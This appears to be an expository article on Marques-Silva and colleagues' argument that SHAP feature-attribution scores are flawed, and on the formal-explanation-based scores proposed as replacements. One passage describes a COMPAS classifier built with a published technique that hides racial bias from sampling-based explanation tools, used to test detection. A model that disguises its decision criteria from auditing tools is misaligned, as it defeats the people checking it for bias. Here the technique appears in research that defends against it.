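# João Marques-Silva's proposals for corrected feature attribution from formal explanations

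## Why does Marques-Silva say that SHAP scores need correcting?

João Marques-Silva is a computer scientist at ICREA, a Catalan research institution, and at the University of Lleida in Spain. He studies logically guaranteed explanations of machine-learning predictions. Since 2023, he and his co-authors, mainly Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé, have argued that SHAP, the most popular tool for explaining predictions, estimates the wrong quantity.

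A machine-learning model takes a list of inputs, called features (a patient's age, blood pressure and so on), and returns a class or a number. Feature attribution gives each feature a score for its importance to one prediction. The input being explained and its prediction are together called the instance. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 to calculate these scores using arithmetic from game theory.

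### From Shapley values to SHAP scores

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Such a game has a set $F$ of players and a characteristic function $v$, a rule that gives every set of players a worth. Suppose the players join one at a time. Each newcomer changes the worth of the group by some amount, the newcomer's marginal contribution. The Shapley value of player $i$ is that contribution averaged over all orders in which the players can join:

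$$\mathrm{Sv}(i)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For a given $v$, no other rule satisfies Shapley's axioms. Under one of these axioms, a player who never changes the worth of any group gets zero. The values of all players add up to $v(F)-v(\emptyset)$.

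To explain a prediction, treat the features as the players. Someone still has to decide what a set of features is worth, and Shapley's theory leaves that open. SHAP adopts an earlier proposal by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko: the worth of $S$ is the model's expected output when the features in $S$ keep the values they have in the instance and the rest vary. For a model $f$ and an instance with input $\mathbf{z}$,

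$$v_e(S)=\mathbf{E}\bigl[f(\mathbf{x})\mid x_i=z_i\text{ for all }i\in S\bigr]$$

A feature's SHAP score is its exact Shapley value under $v_e$. The scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for the instance and its average output. Marques-Silva and his co-authors usually compute that average by treating every input as equally likely.

### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

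The yardstick they hold against SHAP scores comes from logic. A weak abductive explanation (WAXp) is a set of features whose values, once fixed, guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are:

$$\forall \mathbf{x}:\ \bigl(x_i=z_i\text{ for all }i\in S\bigr)\rightarrow f(\mathbf{x})=f(\mathbf{z})$$

An abductive explanation (AXp) is a WAXp from which no feature can be dropped. A contrastive explanation (CXp) is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the prediction while the remaining features stay fixed. When the output is a real number, a prediction counts as the same if it is within some small tolerance $\delta$ of the original.

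The function "if $x_1$ then $x_2$, else $x_3$", with all features 0 or 1, outputs 1 for the instance (1,1,1). Fixing $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantees that output. So does fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$, because then both branches return 1. The AXps are therefore {1,2} and {2,3}, and the CXps are {2} and {1,3}. Here, as in general, AXps and CXps are dual, meaning that each AXp is a minimal set containing at least one feature from every CXp, and vice versa.

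A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp (equivalently, by the duality, in at least one CXp) and irrelevant otherwise. If fixing a set of features guarantees the prediction, fixing the set without its irrelevant features still guarantees it. For this reason, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) calls irrelevant features "absolutely unimportant". Marques-Silva concludes that irrelevant features should have a score of 0 and relevant features a nonzero score, though it is disputed whether relevance is the right test of importance.

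### A relevant feature that scores zero

*SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) works through the neatest example, which Létoffé devised. The model has two binary features and a parameter $\alpha$, which can be any number except 0.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1-6\alpha$ |
| 0 | 1 | $1+2\alpha$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

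The instance is (1,1), with output 1. Fixing $x_1=1$ guarantees the output, but fixing $x_2=1$ doesn't. So {1} is the only AXp, which makes $x_1$ relevant and $x_2$ irrelevant.

Now the SHAP scores. With nothing fixed, the average of the four rows is $1-\alpha$. With $x_1$ fixed it is 1. With $x_2$ fixed it is the average of $1+2\alpha$ and 1, which is $1+\alpha$. With both fixed it is 1. Two features can join in only two orders, each with weight one half:

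| Feature | contribution if it joins first | contribution if it joins second | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $1-(1-\alpha)=\alpha$ | $1-(1+\alpha)=-\alpha$ | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $(1+\alpha)-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha$ | $1-1=0$ | $\alpha$ |

For positive $\alpha$, fixing $x_1$ raises the expected output when $x_2$ is free and lowers it by the same amount when $x_2$ is already fixed. These contributions cancel, so $x_1$ scores 0 even though it determines the output on its own. The other feature, $x_2$, scores $\alpha$, which can be arbitrarily large.

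(Readers who check this against Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, will find a misprint. Their table has −3 as the first output for $\alpha=1/2$. The right value is −2, and with −3 the score of $x_1$ would come out at 1/8.)

The problem comes from the two rows where $x_1=0$. Their outputs don't affect whether $x_1=1$ guarantees the prediction, but they enter the averages, so the scores depend on them. This is Marques-Silva and colleagues' general objection, and they attribute the problem to the expected-output characteristic function, not to Shapley's formula. The example also doesn't require equally likely inputs. Under any other distribution in which the two features are independent and every value has nonzero probability, a different output in the first row makes the score zero again.

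### How common the problem is

A model constructed to have the fault shows only that the fault can occur. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) searched for it in all 65,536 Boolean functions of four variables. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 instances. For each instance, they computed every feature's exact SHAP score and relevance from the function's truth table. The last row below comes from Marques-Silva's 2026 talk, which extends the same count.

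| Problem | functions with at least one such instance | share of functions | cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature scores above or below 0 | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one (by absolute score) | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| A relevant feature scores 0 and an irrelevant one does not | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |
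| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score of all | 1,248 | 1.90% | 1,664 |

These percentages are the shares of functions that have a problem in at least one of their 16 instances. The rates per instance are much lower. The combination in Létoffé's example, where a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one does not, occurs in 5,728 of 1,048,576 instances, or about one in 183.

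The headline figure of 99.67% is also the least damaging because, as Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge, a small non-zero score on an irrelevant feature would be tolerable if the feature stayed at the bottom of the ranking. The second row matters more, since people mostly use the scores to rank features. The problem in that row affects at most one instance in ten.

In one of their worst cases, the function returns 1 for every input except (0,0,0,0), (0,0,1,1) and (0,1,0,1), and the instance is (0,0,0,1), with output 1. Changing $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ alone flips the output. Changing $x_1$ never does while the other three stay fixed, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. Yet its SHAP score is about −0.172, while the three relevant features score about 0.120 each. The score for $x_1$ is negative because all three exceptions have $x_1=0$, so learning that $x_1=0$ makes an output of 1 less likely on average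 over all inputs. A reader who assumes that the score with the largest absolute value marks the feature that keeps the output at 1 for this instance will wrongly pick $x_1$.

Most Boolean functions don't resemble the models people train, so the two researchers also fitted decision trees to six public datasets with six to ten binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 3.1% to 59.4% of instances, depending on the dataset, and in more than half of instances for three of the datasets. For one instance of the dataset xd6, two irrelevant features ranked above six relevant ones. This suggests that misleading rankings are a practical problem for small trees. No relevant feature scored exactly 0 in any of the six trees, so that problem appears to be mostly theoretical.

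### Are the examples artificial?

In their 2024 paper, Létoffé and colleagues address several versions of a possible objection that the examples are hand-picked. In response to the concern that there may be only a few such functions, they prove that Boolean functions with a non-zero score on an irrelevant feature exist for every number of variables from three upwards. They prove similar results for the other problems, some only for odd or even numbers of variables. These are existence proofs, so they don't show how common such functions are.

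Another version concerns class labels. An expected output makes sense only if the outputs are numbers, and class labels are often arbitrary. Marques-Silva shows that the choice of labels affects the scores by comparing two decision trees of identical shape. In both, $x_1=1$ guarantees class 1. Two leaves that the instance never reaches are labelled 4 and 7 in one tree, and 2 and 3 in the other. The SHAP scores of the three features are 0, 0.083 and −0.5 in the first tree, and 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222 in the second. Létoffé's example shows that the problem also arises in regression, where the outputs are real quantities. With $\alpha=1/4$, its outputs are −1/2, 3/2 and 1. The objection that nobody should average arbitrary labels is fair, but it defends SHAP only for classification.

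That leaves the objection that real models don't jump between three values. So Létoffé and colleagues built a continuous one. It is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in the input. Researchers value the property because it limits how far a tiny nudge to the input can move a prediction. Both features range over [0,2] and the instance is again (1,1). For positive $\alpha$ their function amounts to:

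| | $x_1\le 1$ | $x_1\ge 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2\le 1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1+4\alpha(x_1-1)$ |
| $x_2\ge 1$ | $x_1+28\alpha(x_1-1)(x_2-1)$ | $x_1+4\alpha(x_1-1)(2-x_2)$ |

Every added term contains the factor $(x_1-1)$, so at $x_1=1$ they all vanish and the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. The only AXp is therefore still {1}. The constants 28 and 4 keep the four expected values at $1-\alpha$, 1, $1+\alpha$ and 1, so the SHAP scores are still 0 and $\alpha$. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) repeats the example with $\alpha=1/4$ but prints the expected values for $\alpha=1/2$. The score of $x_2$ should be 1/4, but the error does not affect the argument.

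This function still has creases where its pieces meet. For differentiable models the 2024 paper only sketches a construction: replace the function in a thin strip around each crease with polynomials that match its values and first $n$ derivatives at the edges, and choose them so that the averages don't move. There is an easier way, which the paper doesn't use. On the same square, take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+3\alpha\,(x_1-1)^2\bigl(1-6(x_2-1)^2\bigr)$$

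The average of $(x-1)^2$ over [0,2] is 1/3. Fixing $x_2=1$ thus gives an expected output of $1+\alpha$, fixing nothing gives $1-\alpha$, and fixing $x_1=1$ gives 1. The scores are again 0 and $\alpha$, so the problem can arise even for a polynomial, which is infinitely differentiable.

A relevant feature can score 0 without specially chosen constants. If the model is $f=x_1$ on [0,2] and the instance has $x_1=1$, the output equals the average output, so there is no difference to share out and the model's only feature scores 0. The second half of the example, where an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score, is harder to construct.

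### Errors of the SHAP tool

The scores discussed so far are exact, but the SHAP tool usually estimates them by sampling, because exact computation is infeasible for most models. The estimates introduce their own errors, which Huang and Marques-Silva measured separately. They gave the tool uniform samples from their six decision trees, so that it worked under the same assumptions as the exact calculation, and compared its feature rankings with the exact ones over 3,200 instances.

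The rankings agreed completely in 113 instances, or 3.53%. The tool put more than four pairs of features in the wrong order in over 70% of instances, and more than eight in close to 30%. Complete agreement is a strict standard, though. Ten features form 45 pairs, and a random shuffle would get about 22 of them wrong. The tool got more than 16 wrong in only eight instances, so it did better than chance, but the exact order of its rankings was still unreliable.

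More samples or a better estimator would reduce the tool's errors but would not correct faults in the exact score. In Létoffé's example, even a perfect estimator returns 0 for $x_1$. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore use separate names for the theoretical and estimated scores, and they base their case against SHAP mainly on the theoretical ones.

### The defence from SHAP's record

Zezhen He, in a 2025 doctoral thesis and a paper of the same year with Yaron Shaposhnik, grants that some studies have found limitations in SHAP but defends it by pointing to its uses. According to the passage that Létoffé and colleagues quote in their 2026 overview, SHAP has "contributed to significant discoveries in science, engineering, and business", with publications in journals such as *Science* and *Nature Communications*, and Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. He and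 Shaposhnik have a stake in the matter, because their own method for explaining why a model gives two observations different values builds on SHAP, according to *Explaining Model Behavior Across Space and Time*, a Technion seminar abstract for their work.

Létoffé and colleagues reply that "rigor cannot be established by popularity". They also reject the softer position that experts in the field can catch bad scores by inspecting them, because such checks are error-prone for complex models. They want the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP to be reassessed.

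They are right on the narrow point, because a citation count shows that people use the tool but doesn't change the sum in the two-feature example. The discoveries are better evidence, at least where a later experiment confirmed what a SHAP ranking had suggested, since the ranking was then a useful lead. But a tool that supplies good leads can still misrank features, and nobody has measured how often SHAP does so for the models in those papers. The examples and counts are a reason to recheck conclusions that depend on a SHAP ranking alone, but they don't show that any particular published finding is wrong.

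## How can abductive explanations be turned into importance scores?

An AXp identifies features without weighting them, and one prediction can have many AXps. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) listed up to a million AXps for each of 94,174 predictions by naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple probabilistic models. The average was 29,207.5 AXps per prediction, and some predictions reached the limit.

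Even three AXps can be awkward to use. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants the money for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all three conditions has the AXps {Age, Purpose}, {Credit} and {Bank}. Someone who sees only {Age, Purpose} can't tell that the credit score would have been enough on its own. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for combining all the AXps into one score per feature.

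### Who proposed what

The counting started in the 2020 paper, where Marques-Silva and his co-authors tallied how often each feature occurred in the AXps of a prediction. They took the five most common features and checked how many of SHAP's top five were among them. They graded Anchor, a tool that searches for a sufficient set of features by sampling, in much the same way. Both tools usually picked common features, but Anchor picked none of them in more than 2,000 cases. Biradar and colleagues later called this count the "hit rate" and treated it as a forerunner of one of their own scores, though Marques-Silva and his co-authors had used it only to grade other tools.

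In 2023 Huang and Marques-Silva suggested aggregating AXps as an alternative to SHAP but, according to Biradar and colleagues, did not propose a concrete measure. Two groups then independently proposed measures. In *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023), Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey defined formal feature attribution (FFA) as the proportion of a prediction's AXps that contain a given feature. Biradar and colleagues defined three indices, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2024. Marques-Silva did not co-write either paper, but he has written with one author of each, Alexey Ignatiev and Yacine Izza.

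The three indices also appear in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick, 2021), where they aggregate CXps, which are minimal sets of features whose change alters the output.

### Three ways to count

Write $\mathbb{A}_i$ for the set of AXps that contain feature $i$. The indices are:

$$\text{Holler-Packel}=|\mathbb{A}_i|\qquad \text{Deegan-Packel}=\sum_{S\in\mathbb{A}_i}\frac{1}{|S|}\qquad \text{responsibility}=\max_{S\in\mathbb{A}_i}\frac{1}{|S|}$$

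A feature's Holler-Packel score is the number of AXps that contain it. The Deegan-Packel score also adds up these AXps, but divides each one's point equally among its features, so an AXp with four features adds a quarter of a point to each feature's score. The responsibility score depends only on the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature. A feature in no AXp scores 0 on all three.

Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel are power indices, which game theorists devised to measure each voter's influence on the outcome of a vote. Responsibility adapts a measure of causal strength by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. FFA is the Holler-Packel index divided by the total number of AXps, and Yu and colleagues' weighted version (WFFA) is the Deegan-Packel index divided by the same number. Dividing by this number doesn't change how features rank within one prediction.

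The table compares the loan with a small decision tree. The tree returns 1 if $x_4=1$ and at least one of $x_1$ and $x_3$ is 1. It never uses $x_2$. When every feature is 1, its AXps are {1,4} and {3,4}.

| Index | Age | Purpose | Credit | Bank | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
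| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Holler-Packel gives all four loan features the same score because it ignores the length of an AXp. Credit, which is sufficient alone, therefore scores no higher than Age, which is sufficient only with Purpose. On the tree, Responsibility wrongly ties $x_4$ with $x_1$ and $x_3$, although $x_4$ is in every AXp and changing it alone flips the output. Deegan-Packel avoids both problems, ranking Credit above Age and $x_4$ above $x_1$ and $x_3$.

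The tree's pattern also appears in a trained model. Yu and colleagues explain one prediction from a small boosted-tree model of income. The prediction has two AXps, {Education, Hours} and {Education, Status}. FFA gives Education a score of 1 and gives Hours and Status 1/2 each. Responsibility would give all three features 1/2.

### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by listing properties and proving that no other index has them all. All three indices share two of these properties. Symmetry means that renaming the features leaves each feature's score unchanged. Null feature, a property that SHAP scores violate, means that a feature in no AXp scores 0.

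The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel scores also satisfy minimal monotonicity, which compares a feature's scores in two instances, possibly of different models. If all the feature's AXps in the first instance are also AXps in the second, its score in the first can't be higher than in the second. It follows that the scores are equal when the feature has the same AXps in both.

These two indices differ only in the total that the scores must add up to, which is the combined size of all the AXps for Holler-Packel and the number of AXps for Deegan-Packel. Given that total, induction on the number of AXps determines the scores. If there is only one AXp, symmetry splits the total equally among its features. If there are more, monotonicity gives any feature missing from at least one of them the same score as in an instance that has only the AXps containing it. That instance has fewer AXps, so the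 score is already known. The features in every AXp then share the rest of the total equally.

So the theorems don't favour one index over the other. The choice of total determines the index, and few users would have an opinion beforehand about what the total should be.

Responsibility needs different axioms:

- **Minimum size monotonicity:** the smaller the smallest AXp containing a feature, the higher the feature's score.
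- **Unit efficiency:** a feature that forms an AXp on its own scores 1.
- **Contraction:** if several relevant features merge into one, the merged feature can't score more than they did in total. The two amounts are equal if the merged features form a smallest AXp for each of them.

These axioms determine each feature's score. If a prediction's only AXp has $k$ features, merging them produces one feature that guarantees the prediction by itself, so it scores 1 by unit efficiency. By contraction, the original features' scores must add up to 1, and by symmetry each is $1/k$. Minimum size monotonicity extends this result to every feature for which the smallest AXp containing it has $k$ members.

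Biradar and colleagues also prove that no index whose scores always add up to 1 can satisfy minimal monotonicity, symmetry and null feature. If {1,2} is the only AXp, features 1 and 2 must score 1/2 each. If {3,4} is also an AXp, features 1 and 2 still belong to the same AXps, so they keep their scores of 1/2. Features 3 and 4 each get 1/2 by the same argument, and the total is 2.

This impossibility matters only to people who want to compare scores across instances. WFFA scores add up to 1, and they avoid the contradiction by dropping from 1/2 to 1/4 when the second AXp appears. That drop seems reasonable for a share when the prediction gains another sufficient reason.

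### Finding a hidden bias

For an empirical test, Biradar and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida with their risk ratings. They trained a classifier using a published method for fooling SHAP and LIME, another popular attribution tool. The classifier judges realistic inputs by race but switches to harmless synthetic features on the unrealistic inputs that such tools generate. A good method should rank race first for most defendants. The results of the SHAP test, with two synthetic features, were:

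| Method | race first | synthetic feature 1 first | synthetic feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 41.6% | 25.2% | 21.5% |
| Responsibility | 94.6% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Holler-Packel | 86.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Deegan-Packel | 86.7% | 14.6% | 14.8% |

The responsibility row adds up to more than 200% because features with equal scores share a rank. Synthetic feature 2 took or shared first place in 61.8% of cases, so race was alone in first place in at most 38.2%. By that standard, responsibility did no better than SHAP in this run. Over ten versions of the dataset, SHAP did worse, ranking race first in 24% of cases on average, while responsibility ranked race alone in first place in at most 33%. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel did much better than either because they rarely ranked a synthetic feature first.

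The synthetic features are relevant in the formal sense. An AXp must guarantee the prediction on every possible input, including the unrealistic ones where the classifier uses those features, so they occur in AXps. The test also favors the new indices, because the disguise targets tools that sample. Biradar and colleagues didn't try a disguise aimed at AXps.

### The cost of listing every explanation

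All three indices require the complete list of AXps, which can grow exponentially with the number of features. This is manageable for naive Bayes classifiers, for which the 2020 program took at most 12 seconds to list a million AXps. For most other models, finding each AXp requires repeated calls to an automated reasoner.

Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, timed WFFA on several kinds of model. It took less than 0.04 seconds per prediction on single decision trees. On boosted trees for the Vehicle dataset, it took 433 seconds on average, compared with 0.001 seconds for SHAP. Yu and colleagues show that checking whether a feature's FFA exceeds a given threshold is at least as hard as checking whether the feature is relevant, which for some classifiers is thought to be harder than NP-complete problems.

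Biradar and colleagues compute the full list with an algorithm called MARCO. Yu and colleagues use a version of it that they can stop at any time:

1. Choose a minimal set of features that contains at least one member of every AXp found so far.
2. Ask the reasoner whether changing only those features can alter the prediction.
3. If it can, the set is a CXp. Record it and never choose it again.
4. If it can't, the remaining features guarantee the prediction. Drop features from them one at a time until an AXp is left, and record that.

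The algorithm nominally searches for CXps and produces AXps as a by-product. Early on, it has found few AXps, so most of its candidate CXps fail, and each failure yields a new AXp. Stopping the search early gives an estimate of FFA from the AXps found by then.

Yu and colleagues tested the estimates on images of the digits 1 and 3, shrunk to 100 pixels so that they could compute exact FFA values. The absolute errors, summed over all pixels, were 5.74 after ten seconds and 2.67 after twenty minutes, compared with 10.07 for SHAP's rescaled scores. For full-size images of 784 pixels they had no exact values and compared the estimates with their own two-hour run, which shows only that the estimates stabilize. The AXps found early aren't a random sample, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether the estimates converge quickly in general.

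They also compared SHAP's rankings with exact FFA on 11 tabular datasets. The average rank correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.27, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so the two methods clearly measure different things. The low correlations are evidence against SHAP only if one already accepts FFA as the standard, and Yu and colleagues state their conclusion with that condition. FFA and WFFA were almost identical apart from scale in their experiments, so the loan example may exaggerate how often the choice between them matters.

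### Features as voters

Marques-Silva's own group responded in May 2024 with *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues), in which features are voters and a set of fixed features is a coalition. A coalition wins if it guarantees the prediction, so the winning coalitions are the WAXps, and the AXps are the ones that need every member to win. The paper's notion of importance comes from Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, who in 1954 defined a voter's power as the chance of being critical to a win. A feature is critical for a set if the set is a WAXp and stops being one when the feature is removed.

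In this framework a score combines a characteristic function with a power index, which sets the weight of each change in worth that a feature causes. If only AXps are worth 1, the framework yields the three indices above. If all WAXps are worth 1, other indices become usable:

- **Shapley-Shubik** is the Shapley value of this game, and so the corrected SHAP score.
- **Banzhaf** is the share of all sets containing the feature for which it is critical.
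- **Johnston** gives each WAXp one point to split equally among its critical features, if it has any.
- **Andjiga** adds up 1/size over the WAXps for which the feature is critical, then divides by the number of WAXps.

They also introduce a coverage score, which is the share of inputs that match the instance on at least one AXp containing the feature.

They object to Holler-Packel using a prediction with the AXps {1}, {2,3,4,5,6} and {2,3,4,5,7}. Feature 1 is sufficient alone but scores 1, while features 2 to 5 each score 2. The loan example has the same fault, but it is worse here because the weaker features rank strictly higher. The Banzhaf scores are 61/64 for feature 1 and 3/64 for feature 2.

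Létoffé and colleagues argue against responsibility with a case where one AXp is {1,8} and the others consist of feature 2 with any two of features 3 to 7. (They say there are ten of these but print {2,5,6} twice and omit {2,6,7}.) Responsibility gives feature 1 a score of 1/2 and feature 2 only 1/3, although feature 2 is in ten AXps and feature 1 in one. Banzhaf reverses the order, with 78/128 for feature 2 and 38/128 for feature 1. They consider it apparent that feature 2 matters more. The intuition is weaker here than in the Holler-Packel case, because someone who wants the shortest sufficient reason would start with {1,8}.

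They found no such simple counterexample to Deegan-Packel. Their complaint is that it breaks duality. The AXps of a prediction determine its CXps and vice versa, so they want a score to be the same whichever list it uses. CXps can also be easier to list. Take the function "$x_1$ and ($x_2$ or both $x_3$ and $x_4$)" with every feature equal to 1. The AXps are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, and the CXps are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. With each score divided by the number of explanations, the results are:

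| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deegan-Packel from AXps | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Deegan-Packel from CXps | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Holler-Packel from AXps | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Holler-Packel from CXps | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When the scores are computed from contrastive instead of abductive explanations, $x_1$ no longer ranks first under the Deegan-Packel index, and it ranks below $x_2$ under Holler-Packel. The Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores don't change. A set is a weak abductive explanation (WAXp) exactly when changing the features outside it can't alter the prediction. Every set in which a feature is critical in the abductive game therefore has a partner in the contrastive game, and both indices give the two sets equal weight.

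Létoffé and colleagues check their scores against nine properties and conclude that Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf are the most interesting. They call two of the properties mandatory: relabelling the classes must not change the scores, and a feature must score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. SHAP scores satisfy neither, but every AXp-based and WAXp-based score satisfies both, so these two properties don't help in choosing among those scores.

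Some of the remaining criticisms of Deegan-Packel are unfair. Létoffé and colleagues list it as failing symmetry, but Biradar and colleagues proved that it satisfies symmetry. The two papers define the property differently, and the failure appears only with a characteristic function constructed for the proof. Interchangeable features do get equal Deegan-Packel scores when AXps are worth 1 and other sets 0. Létoffé and colleagues also criticize Deegan-Packel because its scores don't add up to the worth of the full set under every characteristic function. But the scores add up to 1, as the Shapley-Shubik scores do, if they are divided by the number of AXps. That leaves duality as almost the only formal objection to Deegan-Packel. Even that objection is debatable, because AXps explain why the model made its prediction and CXps explain how to change it, and a feature could matter more for one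 than for the other.

In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva and colleagues repeat the criticism that the results are unsatisfactory and add that the measures of Yu's and Biradar's groups aren't based on Shapley values. The second point is true, but not using Shapley values isn't a fault in itself.

The preferred scores also take more computation. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf may require going through exponentially many WAXps, whereas the earlier indices need only the AXps. They suggest the coverage score as a possible compromise.

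They list the Shapley-Shubik, Banzhaf and Johnston scores as new, but Biradar and colleagues discuss the same three indices in their causal paper, for sets of features whose change can alter a yes-or-no output. By duality, the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf scores in that paper equal those from WAXps. The paper dates from 2021 but has since been revised, so its date alone doesn't show who came first.

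Another problem is choosing between the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices. In *Dimensions of Power*, an independent guide to power indices in explainable AI, Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) explain that the two differ in how they weight coalitions. Banzhaf weights all coalitions equally, while Shapley-Shubik weights each by the number of joining orders that produce it. They call the choice of index for a given explanation task "an understudied problem".

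### Sets that fall short of a guarantee

By 2025 Marques-Silva's group had a criticism of its own approach. A characteristic function that gives every WAXp 1 and every other set 0 can't distinguish a set that rules out nearly all counterexamples from one that rules out none. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed AxFi scores, which give partial credit. A counterexample here is an input with a different prediction that differs from the instance in a minimal set of features, so each one belongs to exactly one CXp. Fixing any feature of a CXp rules out all of its counterexamples. With $n$ CXps, and $w_Y$ counterexamples belonging to the CXp $Y$, the Shapley version of the score is:

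$$\mathrm{AxFi}(i)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{Y\ni i}\frac{w_Y}{|Y|}$$

Their example has three features, and the AXps and CXps are both {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. Every score discussed so far that uses only these lists therefore gives the three features the same value. But the CXps have 1, 4 and 2 counterexamples respectively, which gives features 1, 2 and 3 AxFi scores of 5/6, 1/2 and 1. A raw count like this grows with the number of values a feature can take. The group's code limits that effect by using the proportion of counterexamples instead.

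With all weights set to 1, the formula is the Deegan-Packel index computed from CXps, and WFFA is the same index computed from AXps. Huang and colleagues compared the AxFi and WFFA rankings on Recidivism, a dataset about reoffending, and found that the two often had different top features. The weights account for some of that disagreement, but the disagreement still suggests that the duality problem also affects rankings on real data.

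## What does the corrected SHAP score change, and is its standard of importance right?

AxFi revised a score that the group had proposed a year earlier. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) kept Shapley's formula and replaced the characteristic function. They first posted the paper as *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, and it appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025.

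Létoffé's two-feature example supports their view that the Shapley value itself isn't the problem. Replacing it with the Banzhaf index wouldn't help in this example, because with two players both indices average the same two contributions, $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$.

Avoiding averages over inputs doesn't help either. Baseline SHAP, a rival version, defines the worth of a set of features as the model's output when the other features take fixed baseline values. The paper's appendix applies this to the function "if $x_1=1$ then 1, else $2x_2$", with instance (1,1) and baseline (0,0). The worths are 0 for the empty set, 1 for {1}, 2 for {2} and 1 for both. So $x_1$ again scores 0, while $x_2$, which can't affect the output once $x_1=1$, scores 1.

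### Three requirements

Létoffé and colleagues ask for the two properties that the group's paper on voting power calls mandatory, and also require the characteristic function to work for non-numeric classes, such as species of flower. They use the term "value independence" to mean that scores stay the same after relabelling. They extend it to regression and to relabellings that merge outputs, as long as no other output is merged with the instance's output.

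Marques-Silva's two three-feature trees, which differ only in the values of two leaves, show why SHAP scores violate value independence. The instance's output is 1 in both trees, but the average output is 17/12 in the first, where the two leaves are 4 and 7, and 11/12 in the second, where they are 2 and 3. Adding $x_1$ before the other features therefore lowers the expected output in the first tree and raises it in the second. This is the main reason $x_1$ has a SHAP score of 0 in the first tree and 0.278 in the second.

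Value independence is a reasonable requirement for class labels. It is a weaker objection to common practice, because people often run SHAP on the probability a classifier gives to a class, which doesn't depend on the label. The requirement is hard to defend for regression, where the scores would have to be the same whether a house-price model would otherwise have predicted 2,000 or 2 million.

The requirement about irrelevant features assumes that relevance is the right test of importance, so meeting it is not evidence that the test is right. The three requirements also allow more than one score, since AxFi meets all of them for classification and often gives different numbers.

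### From expected outputs to guarantees

The new functions start from a similarity predicate: $\sigma(\mathbf{x})=1$ if the input $\mathbf{x}$ keeps the prediction made for the instance $\mathbf{z}$, and 0 otherwise. In regression, an output within the threshold $\delta$ of the original counts as the same. Two characteristic functions follow:

$$v_s(S)=\mathbf{E}\bigl[\sigma(\mathbf{x})\mid x_i=z_i\text{ for all }i\in S\bigr]\qquad v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }v_s(S)=1\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

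The similarity-based function $v_s$ is the share of inputs that keep the prediction when the features in $S$ are fixed. The predicate $\sigma$ is the same for both three-feature trees, so both get the scores 1/2, 0 and 0.

Marques-Silva calls $v_s$ "an initial compromise" because it does not correct the scores for Boolean classifiers. If a Boolean classifier predicts 1, $\sigma$ is the classifier itself, so the scores are the same as the old SHAP scores. If it predicts 0, the scores change only in sign. The irrelevant feature that scored −0.172 in Huang and Marques-Silva's survey keeps that score.

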